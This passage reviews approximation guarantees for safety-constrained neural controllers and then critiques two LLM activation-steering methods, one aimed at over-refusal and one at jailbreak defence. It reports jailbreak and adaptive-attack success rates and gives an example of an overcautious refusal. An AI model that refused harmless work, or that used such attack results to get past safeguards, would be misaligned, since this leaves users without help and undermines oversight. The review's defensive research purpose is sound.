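Each recording supplies pairs of a state x_i and the input u_i that the expert chose there. Let D be the region that the recordings cover, and consider a layer of states around D that any trajectory must cross to leave. The developer trains the barrier so that b_θ ≤ −γ at sampled states in the layer, and so that the left side of the barrier condition is at least γ at every recorded pair. Let L_b be the Lipschitz constant of b_θ, and L_q that of the left side of the condition when the input is held fixed. Two density conditions then extend these properties to all the states in between:

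- Every state in the layer is less than γ/L_b from a sampled one.
- Every state in D is at most γ/L_q from a recorded one.

The first makes b_θ negative throughout the layer, so the part of the safe set inside D cannot extend across that layer. The second ensures that at every state in D, the expert's input from the nearest recorded state satisfies the barrier condition.

With γ = 0.1 and both constants equal to 5, every state must have a sample within 0.02. A square region 2 units wide needs about 5,000 evenly spaced states for this, but an expert's trajectories are not evenly spaced. Careful experts stay away from the edge, so the data are likely to be thinnest where the barrier matters most. Their recordings also contain no unsafe states. The designer can treat the outermost recorded states as the layer, which gives up part of the safe set but keeps the proof valid. The proof still assumes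 that all states between the recorded ones are safe, which the loose joint would violate.

### Interval universal approximation

A network can meet its safety conditions and still have bounds too loose for a quick proof, as the two-unit network did under interval analysis. This raises a second existence question: does some network both approximate the target and have tight bounds? *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proved that one exists with rectifier activations. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the result to most common activations:

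For every continuous E* on a compact set and every δ > 0, there is a network such that, for every box B in the set, interval analysis returns a range whose ends are within δ of the smallest and largest values of E* on B.

The ordinary theorem is the special case in which each box is a single state. If safe and unsafe energies differ by at least a margin m, and δ < m/2, then a threshold can be set halfway between them. One pass of interval analysis then proves that the network accepts any given box of safe states, or rejects any given box of unsafe ones.

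The proof adds up step-like functions. For the rectifier, Wang and colleagues use max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)), which is 0 up to x = −1 and 1 from x = 0 onwards. The construction is exponential in the size of the domain, and they prove that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no efficient construction exists.

Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to construct a provably robust network, even from one that is already robust, because networks can encode logic. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, a step function applied to X + Y − 1.5 returns 1 exactly when both are 1. Other steps compute "or" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Its largest output on inputs of 0s and 1s is then 1 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. An efficient way to turn any network into one with tight interval bounds would give that largest output in a single pass, and so would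 solve problems for which no efficient algorithm is known.

Other results limit how tight the bounds can be. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for some one-dimensional data sets of three points, interval analysis cannot fully verify the classification by any rectifier network. This is consistent with the interval theorem, which allows an error δ that the designer fixes before choosing the network. The same paper shows that one hidden layer, which is enough for ordinary universal approximation, is not enough for interval proofs on some simple data sets.

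Tighter bounds help, but they are not always exact. A designer might combine two safety indices a and b, each between 0 and 1, through max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). The true maximum is 1, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 and straight-line bounds give 1.5. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied whether a different network for the same function could make the bounds exact. They found that tighter methods can bound more functions of one variable exactly. But even the tightest bounds that treat each unit separately cannot be exact for functions of several variables that are convex, piecewise linear and increasing, a class that includes the maximum. Splitting on the sign of b − a removes the error in this example, and a designer with a good margin may not need exact bounds.

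### Energies with a built-in lower limit

A built-in constraint avoids verification by making the property true for every θ. Suppose that h is a hand-written energy for the known hazards, N_θ is an ordinary network, and

E_θ(x) = h(x) + max(0, N_θ(x))

Then E_θ is never below h. With h(x) = |x| and a threshold of 1, the cart cannot accept a position beyond 1 metre, however badly training goes. Training can only raise the energy above h, for example by adding a spike at the loose joint. If training fails to add that spike, the joint remains a danger because h does not account for it.

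By the universal approximation theorem, the constrained model can still approximate any continuous target E* that is nowhere below h. For any ε > 0, some network N_θ is within ε of E* − h on the compact set, and replacing its negative values with zero cannot increase the error, because E* − h is never negative. The safety claim comes from the formula, so it does not depend on whether training finds a good approximation.

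### Projection layers for controllers

Most of the recent work builds the constraint into a controller and takes the barrier function as given. Suppose that a motor sets the cart's speed u directly. The barriers 1 − x and 1 + x, with α = 1, require

−(1 + x) ≤ u ≤ 1 − x

If the network outputs a speed of 1 metre per second at x = 0.9, a final layer can reduce it to 0.1 metres per second, which satisfies the condition exactly.

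Min and Azizan generalise this to several inputs and constraints. Let f be the network's proposed output and let the constraints be l ≤ A·y ≤ u, where y is the final output and A, l and u may all depend on the state. Their layer, HardNet-Aff, returns

y = f + A⁺·(max(0, l − A·f) − max(0, A·f − u)), where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Because A·A⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A shows that a quantity below its lower limit moves up to that limit, a quantity above its upper limit moves down to it, and all others stay the same. The formula needs no solver, and training can pass gradients through it.

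Their approximation theorem assumes a compact set of inputs, a continuous A with full row rank, and constraints that some output can always satisfy. If plain networks approximate a class of functions, the projected networks approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The target f* obeys the limits, so the correction to each quantity is at most the corresponding entry of A·(f − f*) in size. Hence

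|y − f*| ≤ (1 + |A⁺|·|A|)·|f − f*|

The factor in brackets is bounded on the compact set, so a sufficiently accurate f makes y as accurate as desired. Without the layer, a network close to f* could still violate the constraints wherever f* only just meets them.

Min and Azizan tested the layer on a simulated unicycle robot that has to avoid two elliptical obstacles. The dynamics and a barrier function for each obstacle were known. A lower cost means better performance on the task:

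| Controller | Cost | Largest constraint violation | Test time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 421.9 | 157.6 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with a penalty for violations | 480.1 | 6.9 | 0.22 |
| Solver that corrects a fixed controller | 948.3 | 0 | 579.3 |
| HardNet-Aff | 518.9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The penalty removed most of the violation, and HardNet-Aff removed all of it. HardNet-Aff's cost was 8% higher than the penalised network's, and it ran about 200 times faster than the solver.

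Full row rank means that the layer can't handle more constrained quantities than inputs. A robot with two inputs and five obstacles breaks this condition. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the full-rank condition with a layer called CAffNet-Lite. When the proposed input is not permitted, the layer projects it onto the boundaries of selected groups of constraints, discards every result that breaks another constraint, and returns the remaining result nearest to the proposed input.

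The number of groups can be large. With 20 constraints and four inputs, there are 4,865, compared with 6,195 in Zhao and colleagues' earlier method. The reduction is greater when the number of inputs is close to the number of constraints. The output can jump as the state changes, so they prove forward invariance using a notion of solution that allows for jumps. They also let training choose how fast the barrier may fall inside the safe set, which is harmless because the learned limit is always zero at the edge. They report that in a simulation of a system whose inputs set its velocity directly, their layer met every trained constraint, while HardNet had some violations.

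### A backup policy instead of a barrier function

These layers start from a valid barrier function, which may be the hardest part to obtain. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) instead derives the constraints from a backup policy, a fallback controller that steers the system into a small base set, where a simple linear controller provably keeps it. The protected set contains all states from which the backup policy safely brings the system to the base set within a fixed time.

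For the cart with momentum, the backup policy could be full braking, and the base set could be a small region of nearly stationary states near the centre of the right half of the track, where gentle control holds the cart. A simpler criterion counts the backup as successful if the cart stops before the edge. At 3 metres per second the cart needs 0.9 metres to stop, so the backup succeeds from x = 0. It fails from x = 0.99, so that state is outside the protected set.

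At each decision, the controller simulates the backup policy and computes how the safety margins along the simulated path depend on the current input. This gives a set of linear inequalities. Inside the protected set, the backup policy's input always satisfies these inequalities, so they always have a solution. A solver then finds the permitted input closest to the output of a second network trained for the task.

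The backup policy is a network trained by reinforcement learning, but nobody has to verify it. If the policy is poor, more of the simulated paths fail and the protected set is smaller. Yun and colleagues prove that a system starting anywhere in the protected set stays safe, whatever the task network's parameters are.

Their Theorem 4.4 applies to a fixed backup policy and a compact part of the protected set, and it assumes that the set of possible inputs is convex. Under these conditions, if plain networks can approximate a class of continuous policies in the supremum norm, then projected networks can approximate every policy in that class that satisfies the backup constraints. This is because projecting a point onto a convex set never moves it further from any member of the set. The target policy's input is a member, so if the proposed input is within ε of it in straight-line distance, the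 projected input is too.

The theorem covers only policies that this backup policy can certify. Whatever the size of the task network, it cannot use a safe manoeuvre from which the backup cannot recover in time. The quality of the backup policy therefore matters a lot. On a vehicle with three state variables, Yun and colleagues evaluated the protected set on a grid of about 4.9 million states. Replacing a hand-designed backup policy with a learned one raised the set's measured share from 0.23 to 0.33 and reduced the sideways tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. The same resolution in ten dimensions would require about 2 × 10²² grid states.

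Their largest test is a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that flies a vertical loop under a 3-metre ceiling. The reference path goes through the ceiling, so the controller must leave it. All 10,000 test episodes were safe, and the position error was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 for the hand-designed backup policy. On one graphics processor, training took 40 minutes for the backup policy and 12.75 hours for the task network. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 and the time per decision from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds.

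In a further experiment, safety depended on the projection layer rather than on how the network was trained. When the researchers removed the layer from the trained quadrotor controller, no episode was safe. When they trained a network without the layer and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse.

The guarantee requires a deterministic model of the dynamics, or a simulator that supplies gradients. It also requires decisions frequent enough that safety at the sampled times implies safety between them. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, constraints based on camera images, and tests on real hardware to future work.

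### A smooth formula and its compact subset

Solver-based controllers can change their output abruptly as the state changes, which can make a machine chatter. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, construct a smooth alternative. At a given state, let the safety and stability conditions be A_i + B_i·u < 0 for i = 1, …, N. Among the inputs u that satisfy them all, their controller picks the one that minimises

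J(u) = the sum over i of (|B_i|² + |u|²) / (−2(A_i + B_i·u))

Every term is positive and grows without limit as u approaches the boundary of its constraint, so the minimum lies strictly inside the permitted region. J is strictly convex, so its minimum is unique, and the minimiser varies smoothly with the coefficients. For one input and one constraint, the minimiser has a closed form, u = −(A + √(A² + B⁴))/B. For the cart at x = 0.9 with the single condition u < 0.1, this gives u ≈ −0.9, so the cart moves inwards at about 0.9 metres per second.

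With several constraints there is no closed form, so Mestres and colleagues train a network to map the coefficients to the input. The same network can be used for every system with the same number of inputs and constraints, whatever the dimension of its state. Rescaling brings all the coefficients into a bounded set, but that set is not compact because it excludes its boundary, where the constraints first become impossible to satisfy together. The universal approximation theorem therefore applies only to compact subsets of it.

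For example, suppose a single input u must satisfy 0 < u < w, which is possible for every w > 0 but not for w = 0. Even if the formula returned the midpoint, w/2, an approximation with error ε would be sure to satisfy both constraints only when w > 2ε, so no fixed ε is enough for every positive w. If the system stays in a compact set of states where the constraints are strictly satisfiable, the coefficients also form a compact set, and w has a positive minimum on it.

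A plain network can closely approximate the formula and still violate the constraints, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a projection layer such as HardNet guarantees that the constraints are satisfied and keeps universal approximation, but makes the controller non-smooth. They leave open how to build a network with all three properties. The size bound they cite is too large to justify the six-layer network they trained for ten inputs and ten constraints. In that case the bound grows as (1/ε)¹⁰⁰, which is about 10¹³⁰ for ε = 0.05.

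In a simulation with two inputs and three obstacles, the plain network kept the system safe when it started from the chosen points and brought it close to the target state, but not all the way. When a solver used the network's output as its first guess and refined it, the system converged to the target. The designer must already know the dynamics, as well as barrier and Lyapunov functions whose conditions can all be met at once.

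### Energies with compact safe sets

Betteti and colleagues do not assume known dynamics. Their network learns a model of the system from recorded inputs and outputs, and an energy function H is part of the model. Its internal state z moves with velocity

(J − R)·∇H(z) + G·u

where u is the outside input. The matrix J is built so that it cannot change the energy, and R so that it can only remove energy. Both properties hold for every θ.

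The energy is |z|²/2 minus terms computed by the network. If the activation in the first hidden layer is bounded, as tanh is, those terms grow at most in proportion to |z|. For some constants c₀ and c₁ that depend on θ, therefore,

H(z) ≥ |z|²/2 − c₁|z| − c₀

With c₁ = 2 and c₀ = 0, for example, all states with energy up to 6 lie within distance 6 of the origin. The set of states below any energy level is thus compact for every θ. When there is no input, the energy never rises, so a model trajectory that starts in such a set stays there.

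An input u can add energy. At a state on the edge of the set, let d be the rate at which R removes energy and let a = Gᵀ∇H measure the effect of the input. The energy cannot rise there if |u| ≤ d/|a|. For example, if d = 0.6 and |a| = 2, the energy cannot rise for inputs of size up to 0.3. The tolerance ρ for the set is the smallest value of d/|a| along the edge. The set is compact for every θ, but the tolerance is not useful for every θ, because ρ is zero if R removes no energy at some edge state where the input has an effect.

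The experiments only estimate ρ. The researchers follow random directions from an energy minimum to the edge, compute the ratio at each point they reach and take the smallest. This can overstate the tolerance, because the smallest value in a sample cannot be below the true minimum. Betteti and colleagues state that a finite set of directions is not an exhaustive proof. A designer who needs such a proof has to verify ρ over the whole edge.

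Their largest example is a small drone with 12 state variables and a network of 43,738 parameters. Trained on half-second flight segments, the energy-based model had an error of 369 over five seconds, compared with 1,364 for an unconstrained network. In one plotted flight, the unconstrained network's trajectory left the certified region after about two seconds, while the energy-based model's stayed inside. On a manoeuvre absent from the training data, the unconstrained network was more accurate over the first half second, but its error then grew quickly.

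The model cannot approximate every vector field, although Betteti and colleagues also write that it can in principle, because its hidden layers are ordinary networks. One counterexample is an oscillator that, with no outside input, settles into the same steady swing from every nearby starting state. In the model the energy never rises, so the states on the swing would need to have the lowest energy nearby. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the model would stand still there instead of swinging. The built-in constraint therefore reduces the model's expressive power, whereas a projection layer loses only functions that break its constraints.

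The certificate applies to trajectories of the learned model. A real drone that moves differently from the model can leave the set even if every input stays below ρ. Betteti and colleagues show how to subtract the effect of a bounded disturbance from the tolerance, but the bound on the difference between the model and the drone has to come from separate evidence.

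## A worked review: energy functions on the hidden states of language models

The guarantees for robots start from a model of how the machine moves or from a description of its unsafe states. A developer who puts an energy function on a language model's hidden states has neither and has to train the function on labelled text. Two recent systems, Energy Landscape Steering and BarrierSteer, use similar networks trained this way, but the claims made for the two systems are quite different.

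### How Energy Landscape Steering works

Models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones too. When asked how to whittle a knife from wood, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, replied that it could not give instructions for making weapons. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes Energy Landscape Steering to reduce such refusals without changing the model's parameters. An accompanying preprint, *Energy-Driven Steering* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2025), gives the settings and the proofs.

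The researchers take 2,000 medical prompts, half harmless and half harmful, and have the language model respond to each one. A simple classifier labels a response a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The hidden states from a response count as good if the model answered a harmless prompt or refused a harmful one, and as bad otherwise.

They then train a separate energy network for each layer of the language model. For a good state h⁺ and bad states h₁, …, h_N, the loss is

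−ln( e^(−E_θ(h⁺)/τ) / (e^(−E_θ(h⁺)/τ) + e^(−E_θ(h₁)/τ) + … + e^(−E_θ(h_N)/τ)) )

with τ = 0.1. The loss falls as the bad energies rise above the good one. With a single bad state, a gap of 1 already brings the loss down to about 0.00005. Like other contrastive losses, this one depends only on differences in energy, so it sets no threshold. The system doesn't need one, because it steers at every token:

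h′ = h − η·∇E_θ(h)

On Llama-3.1-8B, the system takes three such steps per token with η = 0.1 in each of the 15 layers whose energy networks did best on validation data. On Llama-2-7B, it takes 12 steps with η = 0.95 in 12 layers. The networks are small, so the average time per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B rises only from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds.

The preprint is inconsistent on some points that affect what the networks learn. One passage describes collecting hidden states at every token of a response, but the settings list only the last token. The pseudocode stores every refusal as bad, even refusals of harmful prompts, which contradicts the equations. The example given of a harmless training prompt asks how to break into a network and distribute patients' health information.

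### Results on harmless and harmful prompts

ORB-H is a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The table gives the share of prompts that each model answered before and after steering:

| Model | Harmless prompts answered (ORB-H) | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 82.6% | 10.7% → 9.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% → 78.4% | 1.6% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5% → 97.2% | 61.5% → 54.7% |
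| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% → 80.6% | 28.3% → 23.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% → 84.8% | 20.1% → 18.9% |

Jiang and colleagues used 264 harmless prompts from ORB-H and 512 harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the steered model therefore answered about 67 more harmless prompts and 7 fewer harmful ones. The gain on harmless prompts is far too large to be chance. On Llama-2-7B, the steered model answered 5 more harmful prompts. If we treat the steered and unsteered runs as independent samples, both changes on harmful prompts are within sampling noise. The claim that steering keeps the original level of safety is reasonable for these tests, although the measured change on Llama-2-7B was for the worse.

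Another steering method, AdaSteer, came close on ORB-H, with 81.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. But it raised compliance with harmful prompts to 13.5% and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.1% to 66.0%. Energy Landscape Steering left the MMLU score unchanged. For prompts rewritten to get past the model's safety training, it cut the attack success rate from 67.5% to 20.7% on one benchmark but only from 22.3% to 21.9% on another.

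The compliance rates also come from phrase matching, so the test makes the same kinds of errors as the training labels. A reply that says only "That would be illegal" counts as compliance, while one that opens with "I'm sorry to hear about your burn" and then gives good advice counts as a refusal. A network that learned only to avoid the listed phrases would score well on ORB-H. The printed sample answers are fluent and helpful, which suggests that the gain is at least partly real, but the compliance rates don't show how much of it is.

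### Whether the ideal energy exists

Appendix E of the preprint defines an optimal energy function E* that gives every bad state an energy more than m above that of every good state, for some margin m > 0. It then says that the trained network approximates this function, E_θ(h) ≈ E*(h), but gives no error bound. The preprint doesn't cite the universal approximation theorem, which would help justify the approximation only if a continuous E* exists.

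The labels can make that impossible. A language model computes the hidden state at a token from the prompt and the text so far, and it usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that it answers the same harmful prompt twice and begins both times with "This is a sensitive topic". One answer goes on to refuse and the other gives instructions. If every token inherits the label of its response, the hidden state at the word "topic" belongs to both classes. The definition then requires

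E*(h) > E*(h) + m

which no function satisfies.

The researchers collect one answer per prompt, so the training data may contain no such conflict. If it contains none, some function separates the two finite sets, but that is not evidence that the function would also separate new states.

Where labels conflict, the loss has a sensible minimum other than E*. If good and bad states are equally common overall, the best energy for a prefix is τ·ln(p/(1 − p)) plus a constant, where p is the share of its continuations that end badly. A prefix with p = 0.3 gets an energy about 0.085 below that of an evenly split one. The energy is then a forecast of how the response will end, which could be very useful for steering. But prefixes with p = 0.49 and p = 0.51 get almost the same energy, so there is no margin between good and bad.

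Training on the last token alone avoids the conflict, because the final hidden state depends on the whole response, and the prompt and response together determine the label. But the system steers at every token. The first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses, and training only on final states leaves out the hidden states from that point.

### From the ideal energy to the trained network

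Even if a continuous E* exists, the theorem also requires a compact set of states, and the preprint defines the energy on all of hidden-state space without specifying a compact subset. In principle, this is easy to fix by using a large closed ball. The Llama and Qwen models rescale the input of every block to a bounded size, so each block can add only a bounded amount to the hidden state, and all unsteered states lie in such a ball. If the energy's gradient is bounded, the steered states lie in a somewhat larger ball.

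The network's fixed size is a more serious limitation. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, but the first layer of the energy network has only 2,048 units. That layer multiplies the state by a matrix with 2,048 rows, so the state can move in at least 2,048 independent directions without changing the energy. If E* changes by D along such a direction, the supremum error is at least D/2, however well the later layers are trained. The theorem allows the width to grow until the error is small enough, but this network's width was fixed in advance. The limit may do little harm in practice because training affects which directions the network ignores, but nobody has shown that E* is constant along those directions.

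The last-token setting also leaves the energy's slope undetermined in most directions. With a fifth of the 2,000 responses held out for validation, each network trains on 1,600 hidden states. These lie in a flat subspace of at most 1,599 dimensions, so there are at least 2,497 independent directions along which the training states do not vary. For example, suppose there are only two coordinates and the second is zero at every training state. The energies x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ then have the same loss, but a descent step on x₁ + 5x₂ moves the state five times as far along x₂ as along x₁. The gradient error can therefore be large even if the network fits every training state perfectly. A developer could remove this source of error by restricting each step to the directions along which the training states vary.

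### The proofs in Appendix E

Lemma E.1 claims that minimising the loss lowers the energy of good states and raises that of bad ones. Its proof follows one energy value at a time, as if the others did not depend on the same weights. For one good and one bad state, let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of their energies with respect to the parameters. A small training step changes the energies by

ΔE⁺ = −s·(|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻) and ΔE⁻ = s·(|g⁻|² − g⁺·g⁻)

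for some s > 0. The proof keeps the squared terms and omits the product g⁺·g⁻, which is an off-diagonal entry of the neural tangent kernel. If E_θ(h) = θh, with a good state at 1 and a bad state at 3, the omitted term is larger than |g⁺|². The good energy then rises by 2s and the bad one by 6s.

The gap still widens in this example, and for a single pair it cannot narrow to first order, because it changes by s·|g⁺ − g⁻|². The lemma can therefore be partly repaired, but with many pairs, a step that widens one gap can narrow another. The lemma's final claim, that a "well-trained" model very probably gives good states less energy than bad ones, is about the outcome of training, and the evidence for it is the accuracy on validation data.

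Theorem E.1 states that one steering step lowers E_θ whenever η is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of E_θ at the current state. The proof expands the energy to second order and drops the higher-order terms, which is legitimate only for very small steps. A nearly V-shaped energy on the cart's track shows the problem:

E_θ(x) = √(x² + 0.0001)

At x = 0.1 the curvature is about 0.1, so the theorem allows any η up to about 20. A step with η = 1 takes the cart to about −0.9 and raises the energy from 0.1 to 0.9. The statement becomes correct if λ bounds the curvature along the whole step instead of only at its start. Jiang and colleagues chose η by grid search on development data, so the theorem does not cover their settings unless somebody also bounds the curvature.

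A simple practical alternative is to compute E_θ(h′) after each step and halve η until the energy has fallen, which takes little extra computation because the network is small. This would ensure that the energy decreases at one layer for one token. The theorem also treats a single layer, but a change in an early layer alters the hidden states in all later layers, where other energy networks are also steering.

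The appendix interprets the energy probabilistically, with the density of good states proportional to e^(−E_θ(h)/τ). This defines a probability density only if the exponential has a finite integral over all of hidden-state space. On the Llama models the integral is infinite, because the energy is constant along the directions that the first layer ignores. The steering rule does not use the integral, so the problem affects only the probabilistic interpretation.

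According to Corollary E.1, repeated steps carry a bad state to a good one. The proof is meant to show that the gradient tends to zero and that the limit is therefore a local minimum, but the limit could also be a saddle point. The proof then uses Lemma E.1 to equate the local minima with the good states. The lemma only compares the energies of good and bad states. For instance, E_θ(x) = x correctly gives a good state at 0 lower energy than a bad state at 1, yet it has no local minimum, so descent from 1 passes the good state and continues without end. The corollary also concerns infinitely many steps, while the system takes 3 to 12 per token.

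Even a correct proof that steering lowers the learned energy E_θ would not show that it lowers the ideal energy E*. If a steering step reduces E_θ by D, then E* falls by at least D − 2ε, provided that the supremum error ε also covers the steered state. A small enough step also lowers E* if the gradient error is smaller than |∇E_θ|. The appendix does not bound either error.

The experimental results do not depend on any of these proofs. They support the claim that steering makes the two Llama models answer many more of the harmless test prompts, with little measured change in compliance with direct harmful requests. The effect also carries over to other subjects, since the training prompts were medical and the test prompts were not limited to medicine. The experiments give no reason to expect the energy to be correct at every hidden state.

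### How BarrierSteer works

*BarrierSteer: LLM Safety via Learning Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses attackers who rewrite a harmful request until the model answers it. The paper applies nine attack methods to 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a collection of tests for such attacks. A language model trained as a classifier labels each response as safe or unsafe. Every token gets the label of its response, which gives about 2.75 million labelled hidden states for each model.

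By default, the researchers train four barrier networks b₁, …, b₄ on the hidden states of layer 20. A state counts as safe if all four barriers are at least zero. The loss adds

- max(0, −b₁(h)) + … + max(0, −b₄(h)) for each safe state h
- a weight times max(0, m + the smallest b_k(h)) for each unsafe state h

where m is a chosen margin. This is a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every safe state has non-negative barriers and every unsafe state has at least one barrier at −m or below. Unlike the contrastive loss of Energy Landscape Steering, it sets a threshold.

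The labels can conflict here too. Tran and colleagues note that the label does not identify which part of an unsafe response is unsafe. Take one barrier and a weight of 1, and suppose that a share p of the responses with a given prefix are unsafe. The loss for that prefix is lowest at b = 0 if p is below one half, and at b = −m if p is above one half. A prefix from which 40% of responses turn harmful therefore counts as barely safe. The loss for such a prefix can't reach zero, so no barrier satisfies all the labels. However, the system checks every token and can still react when the rest of the response becomes clearer.

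At token t, the method treats the change in the hidden state since the previous token, u₀ = h_t − h_{t−1}, as a velocity. When a barrier is negative, it looks for the velocity u closest to u₀ that satisfies the barrier condition ∇b·u + αb ≥ 0. With one barrier, the answer is

u = u₀ + max(0, −(∇b·u₀ + αb))·∇b/|∇b|²

and the steered state is h_{t−1} + u. This is the projection from HardNet with a single constraint, so it needs no solver. It takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on the small model Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP, an earlier method that runs an optimisation at each such token.

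The default α = 0.01 makes this condition weak. For the right-hand edge of the cart's track, b = 1 − x. If the cart was at 1 metre and is now at 1.2, then u₀ = 0.2 and b = −0.2. The condition requires u ≤ −0.002, so the rule returns the cart to 0.998 metres. But if the cart was at 1.4 metres and is now at 1.2, it is already moving inwards fast enough to meet the condition, so the rule changes nothing and the cart stays outside the safe set.

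Tran and colleagues prove that, under their local assumptions, each step multiplies a violation by at most e^(−α). For α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is about 1% per step, so halving a violation could take 69 steps, while the language model computes a new hidden state at each token. The proof assumes that the barrier condition, which the system checks at one state, holds over the whole step. This assumption could fail when consecutive tokens have very different hidden states, for the same reason that Theorem E.1 fails for large steps. Tran and colleagues present the approximation as an assumption and state that one update may not bring the state into the safe set.

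To enforce K barriers at once, the method replaces them with

B = −(1/κ)·ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

which is never above the smallest barrier and at most (ln K)/κ below it. With four barriers and κ = 100, the difference is at most 0.014. In a further experiment, the researchers trained 14 barriers for separate categories of harm and combined them with κ = 0.01. If all 14 barriers are zero, B is then −264. The combined barrier no longer resembles the smallest one, and whenever the system intervenes, B calls for a much stronger correction. The harmful response rate was 0.86%, compared with 22.77% without steering and 7.59% with κ = 50. The extra strength probably explains part of that advantage.

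### BarrierSteer under attack

The main test used 80 behaviours that were absent from the training data. Each cell gives the value without and with BarrierSteer:

| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
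| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The nine attack methods also produced the training data, so the low rates in the second column show that the barriers work on new behaviours under familiar attacks. For an attack with one prompt per behaviour, zero successes in 80 independent attempts on Gemma-2-9B give a 95% upper bound of about 3.7% on the true success rate.

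The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, optimises its prompts against the defended model. It still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points over repeated runs. Averaging over familiar attacks evidently missed inputs that a search could find.

A larger α helps against the adaptive attack but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, α = 1 reduced the attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts and its MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Tran and colleagues write that the default setting preserves utility. This is true of most of their scores, but GSM8K accuracy on Qwen2-1.5B fell by almost half. Lowering α to 0.001 did not restore it, so the strength of the correction is probably not the cause. Accuracy fell similarly with three other steering methods.

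In one comparison on Gemma-2-9B, the researchers used the learned barrier only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed change to the hidden state. The nine attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time with one fixed change and 12.5% with another, compared with 0% when the correction followed the barrier's gradient. The learned gradient therefore contains useful information at the states the model visited, although these results don't bound its error.

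### What the two papers claim

Jiang and colleagues describe their appendix as a rigorous justification and conclude that steering turns an undesirable state into a desirable one. Tran and colleagues claim a guarantee only if their barriers capture the intended safety property. They write that "the LLM setting does not admit a perfect worst-case guarantee" and give two reasons. The first is that safety data are finite and cannot cover all the possible hidden states and texts. The second is that a hidden state the barrier classifies as safe can still lead to unsafe text, because the later layers and the choice of words come after the check. The second reason would hold even if the network matched its target exactly.

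The more cautious paper does not necessarily describe the better system. One method mainly reduces false refusals and the other mainly reduces successful attacks, and their scores are hard to compare. Both teams tested the unsteered Llama-2-7B on the 250 harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark. Jiang and colleagues report that it answered 13.6% of them, while Tran and colleagues report a refusal rate that implies it answered 58.4%. Different scoring methods or system prompts could explain the discrepancy, which is larger than most of the improvements either team reports.

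The table applies the checks from the earlier sections to both systems:

| Check | Energy Landscape Steering | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Assumes an E* with a margin, which can't exist if one hidden state has both labels | Assumes barriers that capture the safety of the text and states this as a condition; labels can conflict |
| Domain | No compact set named; the settings list last-token states for training, but steering acts at every token | No compact set named; training and steering both use response tokens at layer 20 |
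| Supremum error | No bound | No bound |
| Gradient | Used in every step, without an error bound; in the last-token setting, most slopes are undetermined | Used in every correction, without an error bound; works better than fixed changes in one test |
| Training | Contrastive loss without a threshold; layers chosen by validation accuracy | Hinge loss with a threshold at zero, which can't reach zero where labels conflict |
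| Verification | None; the proofs do not establish that steering reaches good states | None; the paper disclaims a worst-case guarantee, and the adaptive attack finds failures |
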